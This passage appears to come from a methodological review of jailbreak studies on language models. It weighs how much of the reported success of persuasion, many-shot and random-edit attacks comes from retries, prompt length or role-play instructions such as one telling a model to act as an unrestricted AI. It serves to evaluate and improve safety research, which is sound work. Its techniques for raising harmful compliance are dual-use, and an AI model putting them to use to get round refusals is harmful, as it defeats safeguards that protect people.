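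A third re-run comes closest to supplying one. Nguyen and colleagues tested five persuasion techniques on 50 AdvBench requests and counted the best of the five answers. They also ran a rewording attack, in which the target model itself rephrases the request over several rounds and checks for refusals. With the model Qwen3 as judge, the results were:

| Prompt | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
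| Bare request, one attempt | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Rewording attack, five final versions | 0% | 64% | 4% |
| Persuasion, five prompts | 22% | 100% | 36% |

Persuasion clearly beats rewording here. Each attack submitted five answers for judging, though the rewording attack could generate up to 25 to get its five. This is the best evidence in any of the re-runs that the persuasive appeal adds something. But a larger Qwen3 model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the answers, while the small target models did their own rephrasing, so the advantage might come from better writing. The result also depends on the judge. The rewording attack came out ahead on all three models under both a check for common refusal phrases and a classifier trained on human preferences.

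### Later attacks and a better-controlled study

Newer attack papers often keep the original design. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) rephrased 520 requests with five techniques from the same list. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) used a model without safety restrictions to rewrite each of 520 AdvBench requests seven times, once for each of seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as authority, scarcity and liking. A request counted as answered if any of its seven versions succeeded, while the bare request got one attempt.

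The success rate rose on all six models tested, for example from 19% to 72% on Vicuna and from under 1% to 29% on Phi-4. The increases range from 26 to 52 percentage points. The paper reports gains of about 56% to 97% because it divides each increase by the persuasive prompt's success rate.

Extra attempts could explain much of the gain on some models and very little on others. Llama 3 answered 20% of bare requests and 46% of persuasive ones. If every bare request had the same 20% chance on each attempt, at least one of seven attempts would succeed 79% of the time, so retries alone could in principle account for the whole gain. On Phi-4, the same calculation gives about 5%, far below the observed 29%. Something about the rewritten prompts mattered on that model, but it could have been the new wording or the persuasive appeal.

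The comparisons between principles are better controlled than the main result. The same rewriting model produced one prompt per request for each principle, so extra attempts can't explain why authority ranked first on Phi-4 and last on Llama 3. The broad scan by Zeng and colleagues also gave each technique an equal number of attempts, with 60 prompts for every combination of technique and risk category. These rankings suggest that the kind of appeal matters, but the techniques may also differ in how long they make the prompt and how much they soften the request. Without prompts that contain no appeal, the rankings also can't show whether even the best technique works better than a neutral paraphrase.

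A study of a single tactic shows what tighter controls can do. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, examined a tactic in which somebody makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for something smaller. The 40-technique list includes it, but as a single rewritten message, so the model never gets the chance to refuse the larger request. Jordan's test had a real refusal. Nine models received the same small request, in identical words, in four conditions:

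- on its own
- after a larger version of the request
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic
- after a large request on an unrelated topic, also written to draw a refusal

Each condition had ten answers to each of 60 small requests. Two judge models had to agree before an answer counted as compliance, and neither saw the earlier part of the conversation.

The tactic raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after the larger request. Compliance from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. All nine models complied more often after the related large request than after the unrelated one, so having just refused something does not by itself explain the result.

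The harmless question lowered compliance on every model, by 4 to 35 points, so a study that uses it as the only comparison can make a tactic look effective when it does worse than the bare request. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, for example, the tactic raised compliance by 2.3 points compared with the harmless question but lowered it by 15.5 points compared with the bare request.

Jordan's positive results, however, come from a narrow range of requests. The 60 requests asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, for example by asking which one deserved a particular criticism. No model became significantly more compliant on public benchmark requests that the models had sometimes refused.

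### Comparison conditions in six studies

The table covers the original study, three re-runs of its method and two later studies with their own persuasive prompts. The selection is small and centres on one influential method, with Jordan's study included for contrast, so it is not a systematic sample of the field. It leaves out the experiments by Meincke and colleagues, which compare persuasive prompts with neutral versions, and studies that rephrase requests in scientific language or verse. The last column records any use of retries, random text, filler, neutral paraphrase or a sham appeal.

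| Study | Models | Compared with | Attempts per request | Controls used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1 in the scan, 5 in the main test | Bare request in the scan; four other attacks in the main test | 800 persuasive in the scan, bare not stated; up to 400 persuasive in the main test | None |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 29 | Bare request; 14 other attacks | 5 persuasive, averaged; 1 bare | None |
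| Panfilov and colleagues | Open models from a set of 29 | Bare request; three other attacks | 25 persuasive; 1 bare; 24 or 25 for other attacks | None |
| Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam | 6 | Bare request; four other attacks | 7 persuasive; 1 bare | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3 | Bare request; seven other attacks | 5 persuasive; 1 bare, plus 100 bare in a separate test | Retries, on one model |
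| Jordan | 9 | Bare request; harmless question; unrelated large request | 10 in every condition | Equal retries; a kind of sham appeal |

All six studies include a test of the bare request, and five compare persuasion with other attacks. Only Jordan gives the bare request as many attempts as the persuasive version. No study in the table uses random text, filler of matched length or a true neutral paraphrase. The unrelated large request can loosely be counted as a sham appeal, because it reproduces the form of the tactic without the concession that is supposed to make it work.

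Jordan didn't need a paraphrase control, because the final request never changed. The other five studies all create the appeal by rewriting the request, so the lack of this control is their most serious gap. Rewriting alone can have a large effect. When Jordan turned 265 refused requests for usable material into requests for explanations of the same topics, 263 were no longer refused. A neutral paraphrase shouldn't change a request that much, but a persuasive rewrite easily can, by turning a demand for instructions into a wish to understand.

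### What beating another attack shows

An attack that outperforms its rivals matters to attackers and defenders, but the comparison doesn't show why it works, because attacks differ in many ways at once. A persuasive prompt is readable and usually rewords the whole request, while GCG adds gibberish to the unchanged request. In the original comparison, GCG's suffixes came from a search on open models and never worked when the team tried them on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had probably added protection after the GCG paper came out. If so, persuasion's 88-point lead on GPT-4 may largely reflect how well OpenAI had blocked a known attack.

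PAIR is a poor control for a different reason. Panfilov and colleagues list emotional appeals among its strategies, so comparing PAIR with a persuasion attack means comparing two methods that can both use such appeals.

Sometimes a rival attack shares enough with the persuasive prompt to rule out one explanation for that prompt's success. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested the bare request with a short, agreeable phrase added at the end. This raised success by 15 points on Vicuna but by no more than 1 point on the other five models. On those five, adding a few words of any kind was evidently not enough to raise success much. The test doesn't show what a complete rewording without a persuasive appeal would do.

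Most of these studies were designed to measure risk. Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether people with no technical skill could get harmful output by talking to a model as they would to a person. A fluent prompt that works is dangerous whatever makes it work, so a neutral paraphrase would have added little to their estimate of the danger. Trying prompts until one succeeds is also realistic, because a determined user can do the same. Mazeika and colleagues wanted a common test for ranking attacks and defences, and Panfilov and colleagues wanted to forecast how attacks will fare as models improve. The bare request and other attacks are reasonable comparisons for both aims.

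The cause matters when a paper uses its success rates to explain how models behave. Zeng and colleagues conclude from the broad scan that persuasion works on GPT-3.5 much as it does on people. They also suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they understand persuasion better, since attacks on GPT-4 had higher success rates in early trials. But after three trials, attacks had succeeded on only one more request out of 50 with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was ahead by one.

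Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacking model's average success rate correlated more strongly with its scores on social science questions than with its scores in science and engineering. They speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. More capable models score higher on nearly every benchmark, so all the correlations were high. Comparing each attacker's persuasive prompts with its own neutral paraphrases would test the idea more directly.

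## How much compliance do retries and random characters produce?

Several persuasion studies count a request as answered if any of 5, 7 or 25 persuasive prompts works, but try the bare request only once. Two easy controls show how much of the resulting gap could appear without persuasion: sending the bare request as many times, and sending as many randomly altered versions of it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

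If a model has a 5% chance of complying on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once is 40% over 10 attempts and 72% over 25, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K. A study that allows 25 attempts with persuasive prompts but only one with the bare request could therefore report a gain of 67 percentage points even if the persuasive wording has no effect.

Real gains from retries are smaller because requests differ in difficulty. Once an easy request has succeeded, further successes don't raise the ASR, and neither do further attempts on a request the model never answers. In each row of this table, the average compliance rate for a single answer is 5%.

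| Chance of compliance per attempt | ASR, 10 attempts | ASR, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 40% | 72% |
| 10% for half the requests, none for the rest | 33% | 46% |
| Certain for one request in 20, none for the rest | 5% | 5% |

Putting the average compliance rate into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the compliance that independent retries could produce, but measuring the actual rate requires an experiment.

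### Asking the same question again

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, repeating each request verbatim 10,000 times per model. For comparison, they also collected one answer per request using deterministic decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Phi-4 complied with 1.0% of requests under deterministic decoding and with 27.1% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. If every request had had a 1% chance of success on each attempt, Phi-4 would have complied with practically all of them at least once, so the requests must have differed greatly in difficulty.

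Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller version with 50 requests and 100 attempts each. They set the temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, to 0.8, a common default. Llama 2 had complied with none of these requests on a single attempt. Over 100 attempts, it complied at least once with 50% of them according to the Qwen3 judge, and with about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave a figure of 100%, partly because it counted incoherent answers as compliance.

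The same team's persuasion result for Llama 2 was a 22% success rate with five persuasive prompts per request. Plain retries probably don't explain that whole result, but they might. If all the requests were equally difficult, a 50% success rate over 100 attempts would imply only about 3% over five. But requests vary in difficulty, and the paper gives no figure for five plain retries. Zero successes in 50 single answers is compatible with a true compliance rate as high as 6%, and five attempts at that rate could succeed on up to 27% of requests.

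A hundred answers per request are enough to calculate one. If c of the M answers to a request comply, the chance that K of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − (M − c choose K) / (M choose K)

where "M choose K" is the number of ways to pick K answers from M. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, use this formula and average the result over requests, which takes differences in difficulty into account. With 5 compliant answers out of 100, for example, the chance of a success in 10 attempts is 42%. A single set of answers can supply a fair baseline for any attack that uses no more than M attempts.

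### When a repeat is a new attempt

The formula describes an attacker's chances only if the answers come from separate attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that some of theirs did not. One of their prompts never varied, and the target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the hundred answers to each request were effectively one attempt copied a hundred times. Small differences in the wording of the answers hid the problem. The team raised the temperature to 1.0 and reran the whole experiment.

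They now recommend counting how many different responses each request receives. In their repaired experiment, nearly every response was different. A low count is a warning sign, though it may also mean that a filter is returning the same stock refusal.

A high count of distinct responses is weaker reassurance, because the wording can differ while the model's decision to refuse or comply stays the same. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated experiments under deterministic decoding and found that only 12–58% of responses were identical, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0–4.3% of cases. The responses differ because servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch slightly alters the rounding in the calculations. Occasionally this changes which token is most likely, and the rest of the response then differs too.

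Such changes mostly cancel out in an average, but they limit how small an effect a study can detect. *SafeStart* (2026) reran seven models on 472 requests in shuffled order, and the share of harmful answers changed by up to 2.75 points. An increase of 2 points in a single deterministic run could easily be noise.

### How often refusals change on an identical prompt

Decisions change much more often with ordinary randomness. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. The share was 5–12% at temperature 0 and about 13–24% at temperature 1.

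These figures overstate how often a refusal turns into compliance, because they also count changes from refusal to a partial answer and some changes that came from the judge, including at least 9 of the 81 on Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. More frequent changes didn't mean more compliance overall. The average compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, where Larsen suggests the answers may have been less coherent.

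Most of the instability came from requests on the borderline of what a model should refuse. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. This was true of 89% of the 112 copyright requests, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. In a persuasion study with many copyright requests, retries alone would probably raise compliance a lot.

Answers to requests of more than one sentence also tended to be less stable. The correlation was weak and the analysis exploratory, but persuasive prompts usually have several sentences, so the answers to them might vary more regardless of what the prompts say.

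Larsen's models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, and reports that bare requests succeeded 2.7% of the time on average, although just 46.0% of the answers contained an explicit refusal. About half the answers therefore neither refused outright nor did what the request asked, so a study that counted every missing refusal as a success would badly overstate compliance. Even with a true rate of 2.7%, 25 attempts could raise the success rate to as much as 50%.

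### Twenty-five random changes

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how random characters affect compliance across 17 models. The study made 25 random changes to each of 450 requests, either inserting a short string of random characters or altering scattered characters in the request. With deterministic decoding, the most effective kind of change raised the success rate by roughly 11 to 21 percentage points on the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. GPT-4o answered 35% of the unchanged requests, and its rate rose by 3 to 9 points depending on the kind of change.

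Random characters contain no persuasive appeal, yet they could match the result of a persuasion study that reports a 15-point gain from 25 attempts. Altering characters in the request generally worked better than adding a random string. Vega and colleagues suspect this is because altering characters changes how the model splits the request into tokens, which can take the request outside what safety training covered while leaving it readable.

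However, with deterministic decoding, a model gives only one distinct answer to the bare request, compared with 25 to the changed versions. Vega and colleagues therefore reran eight of the models with random sampling and took 25 answers to the bare request as well. The table shows success rates at temperature 0.7 for the five models that had explicit safety training. The figures for altered characters are averages over three kinds of change.

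| Model | Bare, 1 deterministic answer | Bare, 25 answers | String added at the end, 25 answers | Characters altered, 25 answers | Characters altered, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 24% | 21% | 39% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 39% | 30% | 51% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 24% | 17% | 28% | 20% |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 33% | 26% | 52% | 39% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 72% | 61% | 78% | 68% |

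Retries alone raised compliance by 9 to 25 points, about as much as random changes had under deterministic decoding. Adding a random string to the beginning or end of the request produced less compliance than retries alone on all eight models, and the same was true at temperature 1.

Whether altered characters produce more compliance than retries depends on how many flagged answers are required. The last column uses the paper's preferred rule, which counts a request as answered only if the judge flags at least two or three of the 25 answers, depending on the kind of change. Under that rule, altered characters produce clearly more compliance than retries on Llama 2 and Phi 3, slightly more on Llama 3, and no more on the other two models. If one flagged answer is enough, they produce more on all five.

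The stricter rule came from a human check in which three of the researchers labelled 1,220 items, each containing the 25 answers to one request. Among items where no answer complied, the judge still flagged at least one answer in 20% of those with edited characters, 12.5% of those with a string at the end, and 2.4% of those with the bare request. The higher threshold cut the false positives for edited characters to 5%, but it also missed 10% of the real successes.

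One flag was still enough for the bare request. That makes sense if the bare request's false-positive rate is 2.4%, but that rate seems to come from deterministic answers, and 25 varied answers would give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If so, the stricter count understates the effect of altering characters, while the looser count overstates it. On these models, altering characters probably adds something beyond retries, but much less than the headline gains suggest.

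### Why a prompt that worked may not work again

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a method that makes random surface changes to a request until one version draws a harmful answer or the attempts run out. They then resubmitted each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, a prompt usually either kept working or kept failing.

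So a prompt found by a long search has often succeeded by luck. The same applies to the best of 40 persuasive prompts, and researchers should rerun the winning prompts before reporting how well they work. But some of the random versions really were much more likely to get an answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of bare requests on a single try, and the search eventually succeeded on 78% of the requests, so the 46% can't simply come from the easy ones.

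Hughes and colleagues also put the bare request to the models 500 times. On three commercial models, the changed versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests with the same number of attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, they succeeded on 24% of requests, which implies about 7% for plain retries. This is a much larger advantage than Vega and colleagues found. Hughes and colleagues made more attempts and combined several kinds of noise, and the commercial models almost never complied with a bare request the first time, so retries had little chance of succeeding.

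Varying the wording can help even when the changed versions are no better on average. Suppose that one wording in ten gets an answer half the time and the other nine never do. A single attempt with a randomly chosen wording then succeeds 5% of the time. Ten attempts with the same wording succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten the chosen wording never works. Ten different wordings chosen at random and tried once each succeed at least once about 40% of the time.

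Persuasion studies that try a different appeal on each attempt also change the wording each time. This variation gives seven appeals an advantage over seven repeats of the bare request, even if none of the appeals persuades the model.

### Success and the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues reported that the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of attempts, N, according to a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where a and b are constants for each model. For text, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

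Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes this. Biroli collected up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, mostly by adding random noise to a language model's internal representation of the prompt, and tracked the share of requests still unanswered. This share nearly equals −log(ASR) once most requests have succeeded. A power law has a constant exponent, but the exponent here rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Power laws fitted to the first 100 attempts misjudged the share at larger budgets by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the language model and the judge. Biroli's own statistical model, which averages the repeated-attempts formula over requests of varying difficulty, was within a factor of about 1.2.

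Other researchers had reported that improvement eventually shifts from a power law to a faster, exponential rate. Biroli attributes this shift to the small number of requests in the test set. After enough attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from the single hardest request, so the curve follows that request's (1 − p)^N. The shift came sooner in smaller sets.

The absolute rates in this work depend heavily on the judge. One judge flagged 4.4% of the answers and another flagged 0.3%. A human audit found that 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. The exponent drifted under both judges, so the evidence against a fixed power law doesn't depend on which of the two is used.

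Persuasion studies should therefore not estimate a 400-attempt baseline by extending a curve from 25 attempts. When making all the attempts is impractical, Angell and colleagues' method offers an alternative for open models. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate. The method can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

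### What an appeal has to beat

In the first baseline, the bare request gets as many attempts as the persuasive appeal, at the same temperature (above zero) and with the same rule for counting success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline alongside the usual single attempt.

Measured baselines can also make a doubtful persuasion result more credible. In the study based on Cialdini's principles, retries could in theory have produced the whole 26-point gain on Llama 3. But in the experiment by Vega and colleagues, 25 retries raised Llama 3 8B's compliance by only 15 points, from 24% to 39%. The comparison is rough because the requests and judges differed, but it suggests that retries explain only part of the 26-point gain.

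The second baseline is a set of randomly altered requests, with as many versions as there are persuasive appeals and one answer to each, so that the control benefits from variety as much as the appeals do. Altering a few characters in the request is a more demanding test than adding a random string, which produced less compliance than plain retries on every model in the sampled comparison. The altered request has to stay readable, or the model may fail to answer because the text is garbled.

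A study can avoid much of the problem by also reporting the percentage of all answers that comply, which doesn't rise merely because there are more answers. If an appeal raises that percentage, extra attempts can't be the reason.

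## What happens when the length of the text is matched?

Even when the number of attempts is equal, a persuasive prompt may raise compliance just by being longer. None of the persuasion attacks compared earlier used filler of matched length, so the evidence comes from related research. Three studies varied or matched the length of the text around a question, with different results. In one, harmless or meaningless text often raised compliance more than harmful examples did. In another, padding reproduced most of the effect of a written argument. In the third, neutral text of the same length had almost no effect.

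### Prompts full of example dialogues

A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real request at the end. Anil and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The usual explanation, also given in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), is that the model picks up the pattern and continues it. If so, harmless exchanges of the same length should be much less effective as a jailbreak.

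*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts filled with harmful exchanges, harmless ones, an even mix, a single exchange repeated, exchanges written in Lorem Ipsum (mock Latin placeholder text), or continuous prose. The longest prompts held 512 exchanges of about 250 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens in total, about the length of a novel. The study used 50 requests that models had refused when given no examples. The models gave one answer per request at temperature 0, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The results are compliance rates averaged over five runs.

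With eight exchanges, or about 2,000 tokens, the rates were:

| Model | No examples | Harmful | Harmless | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 4% | 90% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 4% | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 29% | 58% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 9% | 8% | 18% |

Meaningless exchanges worked better than harmful ones on all six models, and harmless exchanges worked better than harmful ones on five. With only 50 requests, a rate near 50% has an error margin of about 14 points, but the gaps on the two larger Llama models are much larger. Kim and colleagues conclude that prompt length is the main cause and that the content of the examples matters little.

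The paper's best evidence for length comes from varying the size of the exchanges. When harmful exchanges filled all 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B complied 80–88% of the time, whether there were 128 long exchanges, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. With 512 short exchanges, which fill a quarter of that space, it complied 22.5% of the time. On this model, the number of tokens mattered more than the number of exchanges.

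The case against content is weaker. These are the compliance rates of two models with different fillers, all of about 128,000 tokens:

| Filler | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 15% | 68% |
| Harmless exchanges | 33% | 71% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 68% | 50% |
| Meaningless exchanges | 76% | 10% |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 79% | 4% |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 85% | 8% |
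| Harmful exchanges | 85% | 87% |
| Meaningless prose | 95% | 18% |

Length is the same in every row, but compliance ranges from 15% to 95% on one model and from 4% to 87% on the other. Meaningless prose was the most effective filler on Llama and one of the weaker ones on Qwen. The topic of the harmful exchanges also mattered, although Kim and colleagues found no topic that was consistently more effective. At full length, Llama 3.1 70B complied 43% of the time after examples about discrimination and 100% of the time after examples about crime.

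Compliance also doesn't rise steadily as text is added. Llama 3.1 70B complied 49% of the time after two harmful exchanges, almost never after 16 to 64, and 85% of the time after 512. Kim and colleagues describe this as an early weak point, a decline and a rebound. Qwen 2.5 14B complied 36% of the time with no examples, and less often than that with every filler in the table at full length. A researcher who tests filler at only one length could therefore overstate or understate the effect of length.

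A persuasive paragraph is closer in length to one exchange than to 512. One harmless exchange raised Llama 3.1 70B's compliance from 3% to 83%, while one meaningless exchange raised it only to 4.5%. At this length, the choice of exchange may matter a great deal. In the tests that repeated a single exchange, compliance after one harmful exchange averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 31 points across the five runs. This spread probably comes from using a different exchange in each run, since shuffling identical exchanges has no effect.

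### The instruction at the top of the prompt

After their first experiment, Kim and colleagues opened every prompt with an instruction to play an unrestricted AI. They chose it over two alternatives because it showed the rise, fall and rebound most clearly. The instruction also says that the user has full authority and that withholding information could be catastrophic, which this report classes as appeals to authority and urgency. Both appeals were present in every comparison of harmful, harmless and meaningless text.

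So these experiments measure what filler adds to an appeal, not to a bare request. The first experiment suggests the difference is large. It compared instructions using only harmful exchanges, and one instruction simply described a helpful chatbot. After two harmful exchanges, Llama 3.1 70B complied 49% of the time with the role-play instruction and never with the plain one. Under the plain instruction, none of the six models complied more than 10% of the time until the prompt reached its full length, although a smaller Qwen model reached about 40% at a quarter of that length. At full length, the instruction mattered much less, and Llama 3.1 70B complied 78% of the time even without the role play.

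No prompt combined the plain instruction with harmless or meaningless filler, so the claim that random text can break a model's refusals is supported only for prompts that also tell the model to drop its rules.

### Why the earlier work found that content mattered

Anil and colleagues reported that a many-shot jailbreak becomes more effective as the number of harmful examples increases, following a power law, and that examples on varied topics work better. Kim and colleagues found that effectiveness did not rise steadily and that varied topics gave no advantage. They offer two reasons for the disagreement.

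One difference between the studies is where the examples came from. Anil and colleagues had models without safety training write them, while Kim and colleagues drew mostly on public datasets. New examples might contain patterns that a model's safety training had not covered. Kim and colleagues' results give this some support. They used an uncensored model to write some of the answers in their single-topic sets, and at about 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.2 3B complied 32–100% of the time when given those sets and 0–6% of the time when given the general ones. However, the larger Llama models don't show this gap, and the two kinds of set also differ in how varied their topics are.

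The other reason is that Anil and colleagues measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a given harmful answer. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced their power law on Llama 3.1 8B. When Kim and colleagues gave that model harmful exchanges with the role-play instruction, its compliance stayed close to zero at most prompt lengths. Both results can be right, because a harmful answer can become a hundred times more likely and still be less likely than a refusal, and at temperature 0 a model doesn't produce the less likely answer. Kim and colleagues add that negative log-likelihood tends to fall as a prompt gets longer, which makes it a poor guide to whether a long attack works.

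Safety training may explain why harmful examples did so badly on Llama. Its developers reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Before instruction tuning, the 8B model complied more often after harmful exchanges than after harmless ones, and tuning reversed the order. If the tuned model has learned to recognise a run of harmful exchanges as an attack, their content does matter, but it reduces compliance. Harmless filler would then look effective partly because the harmful examples it is compared with trigger refusals.

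More recent evidence favours Anil and colleagues. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Jailbreak success rose with the proportion of harmful examples on every model, and harmless examples counteracted the effect. Kim and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B show both patterns, depending on the number of exchanges. With eight exchanges, compliance was 90% if they were all harmless, 29% if half were harmful and 4% if all were. With 512 exchanges, the order was reversed, at 33%, 68% and 85%, so a study of only one of these lengths would have missed the reversal.

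Even when added text is harmless, its subject can affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surrounded 80 harmful requests with harmless text about related subjects, and success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.7% to 58.8% as the text grew longer. Unrelated web-page code of the same length had a much smaller effect, although code differs from prose in more than its subject. The results also depended on where in the prompt the request appeared, so filler that moves the request does not control for length alone.

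### Padding an argument between two models

*Reasoning or Rambling?* matched length much more tightly, in a setting where one model tries to talk another out of a correct answer. The persuader, a small Hunyuan model from Tencent, reasons in writing before it composes its message. The researchers could send the target, Qwen 2.5 7B, the message alone or with that reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. Only questions that Qwen first answered correctly counted, and persuasion succeeded if Qwen switched to the wrong answer the persuader was defending.

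The researchers then replaced the reasoning with other text. They matched the number of tokens separately for each question when they used padding, random tokens or the repeated conclusion. Padding here means blank tokens that programs use to make short texts as long as others in a batch.

| Sent with the message | Persuaded | Change from message alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% | |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% | +19.5 points |
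| Padding | 62.3% | +16.0 points |
| Random tokens | 61.6% | +15.3 points |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% | +24.6 points |
| Another model's reasoning | 32.4% | −13.9 points |

Padding reproduced 16.0 points of the 19.5-point gain, or about 82%. Without this control, a reader would have attributed the whole gain to the quality of the reasoning.

Every condition included the persuader's message, which argued for the wrong answer. That message alone persuaded Qwen 46.3% of the time, so it doesn't follow that length accounted for 82% of the persuasion. The experiment shows that padding makes an argument more effective. No condition sent padding without an argument, so the study doesn't show how often padding alone would have changed Qwen's answer.

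The last row is the best evidence in the table that content matters. Reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written about the same question left Qwen less persuaded than no reasoning at all. If only length mattered, any added text should have helped. The researchers didn't match the length of Gemini's reasoning to the original, so the gap between 65.8% and 32.4% may partly reflect length. But a difference in length probably can't explain a fall below the 46.3% seen without reasoning, because padding never pushed the rate that low at any length they tried. They attribute the fall to flawed or conflicting reasoning. For example, Gemini's text might have raised doubts about the answer that the message was defending.

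The reasoning therefore probably contained some parts that helped the persuader and others that hurt, while padding contains neither. The result with padding was close to the original, which could mean that the reasoning's content had little effect or that larger effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

### How much length, and how much conclusion?

An appendix to the same paper varies the amount of added text. Persuasion rose with length for all three kinds:

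| Added text | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

This is good evidence that length itself has an effect in this setting, since padding has no content that could become more convincing as it gets longer. The kind of text matters most when the text is short. Twenty blank tokens added less than 1 point to the 46.3% baseline, 20 random tokens added about 8, and 20 tokens of the conclusion added 16. Those 20 tokens of conclusion added as much as padding as long as the full reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens.

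In another test, the researchers held the total length at 362 tokens, inserted the conclusion into the padding one to ten times, and varied its position. Stating the conclusion once gave about 73% wherever it appeared, and stating it ten times gave 73–74%. The researchers list repetition among the causes of persuasion, but these figures suggest that stating the conclusion once is enough.

That one sentence added about 11 points compared with padding of the same length. This is the study's closest measurement of the effect of meaning with length held fixed, but some or all of the gain could come from having any readable sentence in the padding. A neutral sentence in the same place would have shown whether it did.

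All of these figures come from one pair of small models. The correct answer was always option A, and the persuader's answer was always option D. Swapping the two in a separate check changed the persuasion rates, but the differences between models remained.

### Neutral paragraphs beside an image

Length explains very little in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The team asked 11 models multiple-choice questions about images and kept 920 that all of them had answered correctly. It then added text arguing for a wrong answer, using either simple insistence, a logical argument, a claim of expertise or emotional language. After one such text, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

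An appendix reports a length control for two of the models over four rounds of conversation. One condition replaced each persuasive paragraph with a generic paragraph of matching length that favoured none of the options. Another used persuasive text only in the first round and neutral paragraphs after that.

| Added text | QwenVL 2.5 7B, round 1 | QwenVL 2.5 7B, round 4 | GPT-4o, round 1 | GPT-4o, round 4 |
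|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral every round | 97.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Persuasive once, then neutral | 64.3% | 61.5% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| Persuasive every round | 64.4% | 56.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

In the first round, neutral text lowered QwenVL's accuracy by 2.2 points and persuasive text lowered it by 35.6. For GPT-4o, the drops were 0.8 and 30.1 points. By this measure, length accounts for about 6% of the drop from persuasive text on QwenVL and 3% on GPT-4o. Three more rounds of persuasion had little more effect than three rounds of neutral text, lowering final accuracy by a further 4.9 points on QwenVL and 2.2 on GPT-4o.

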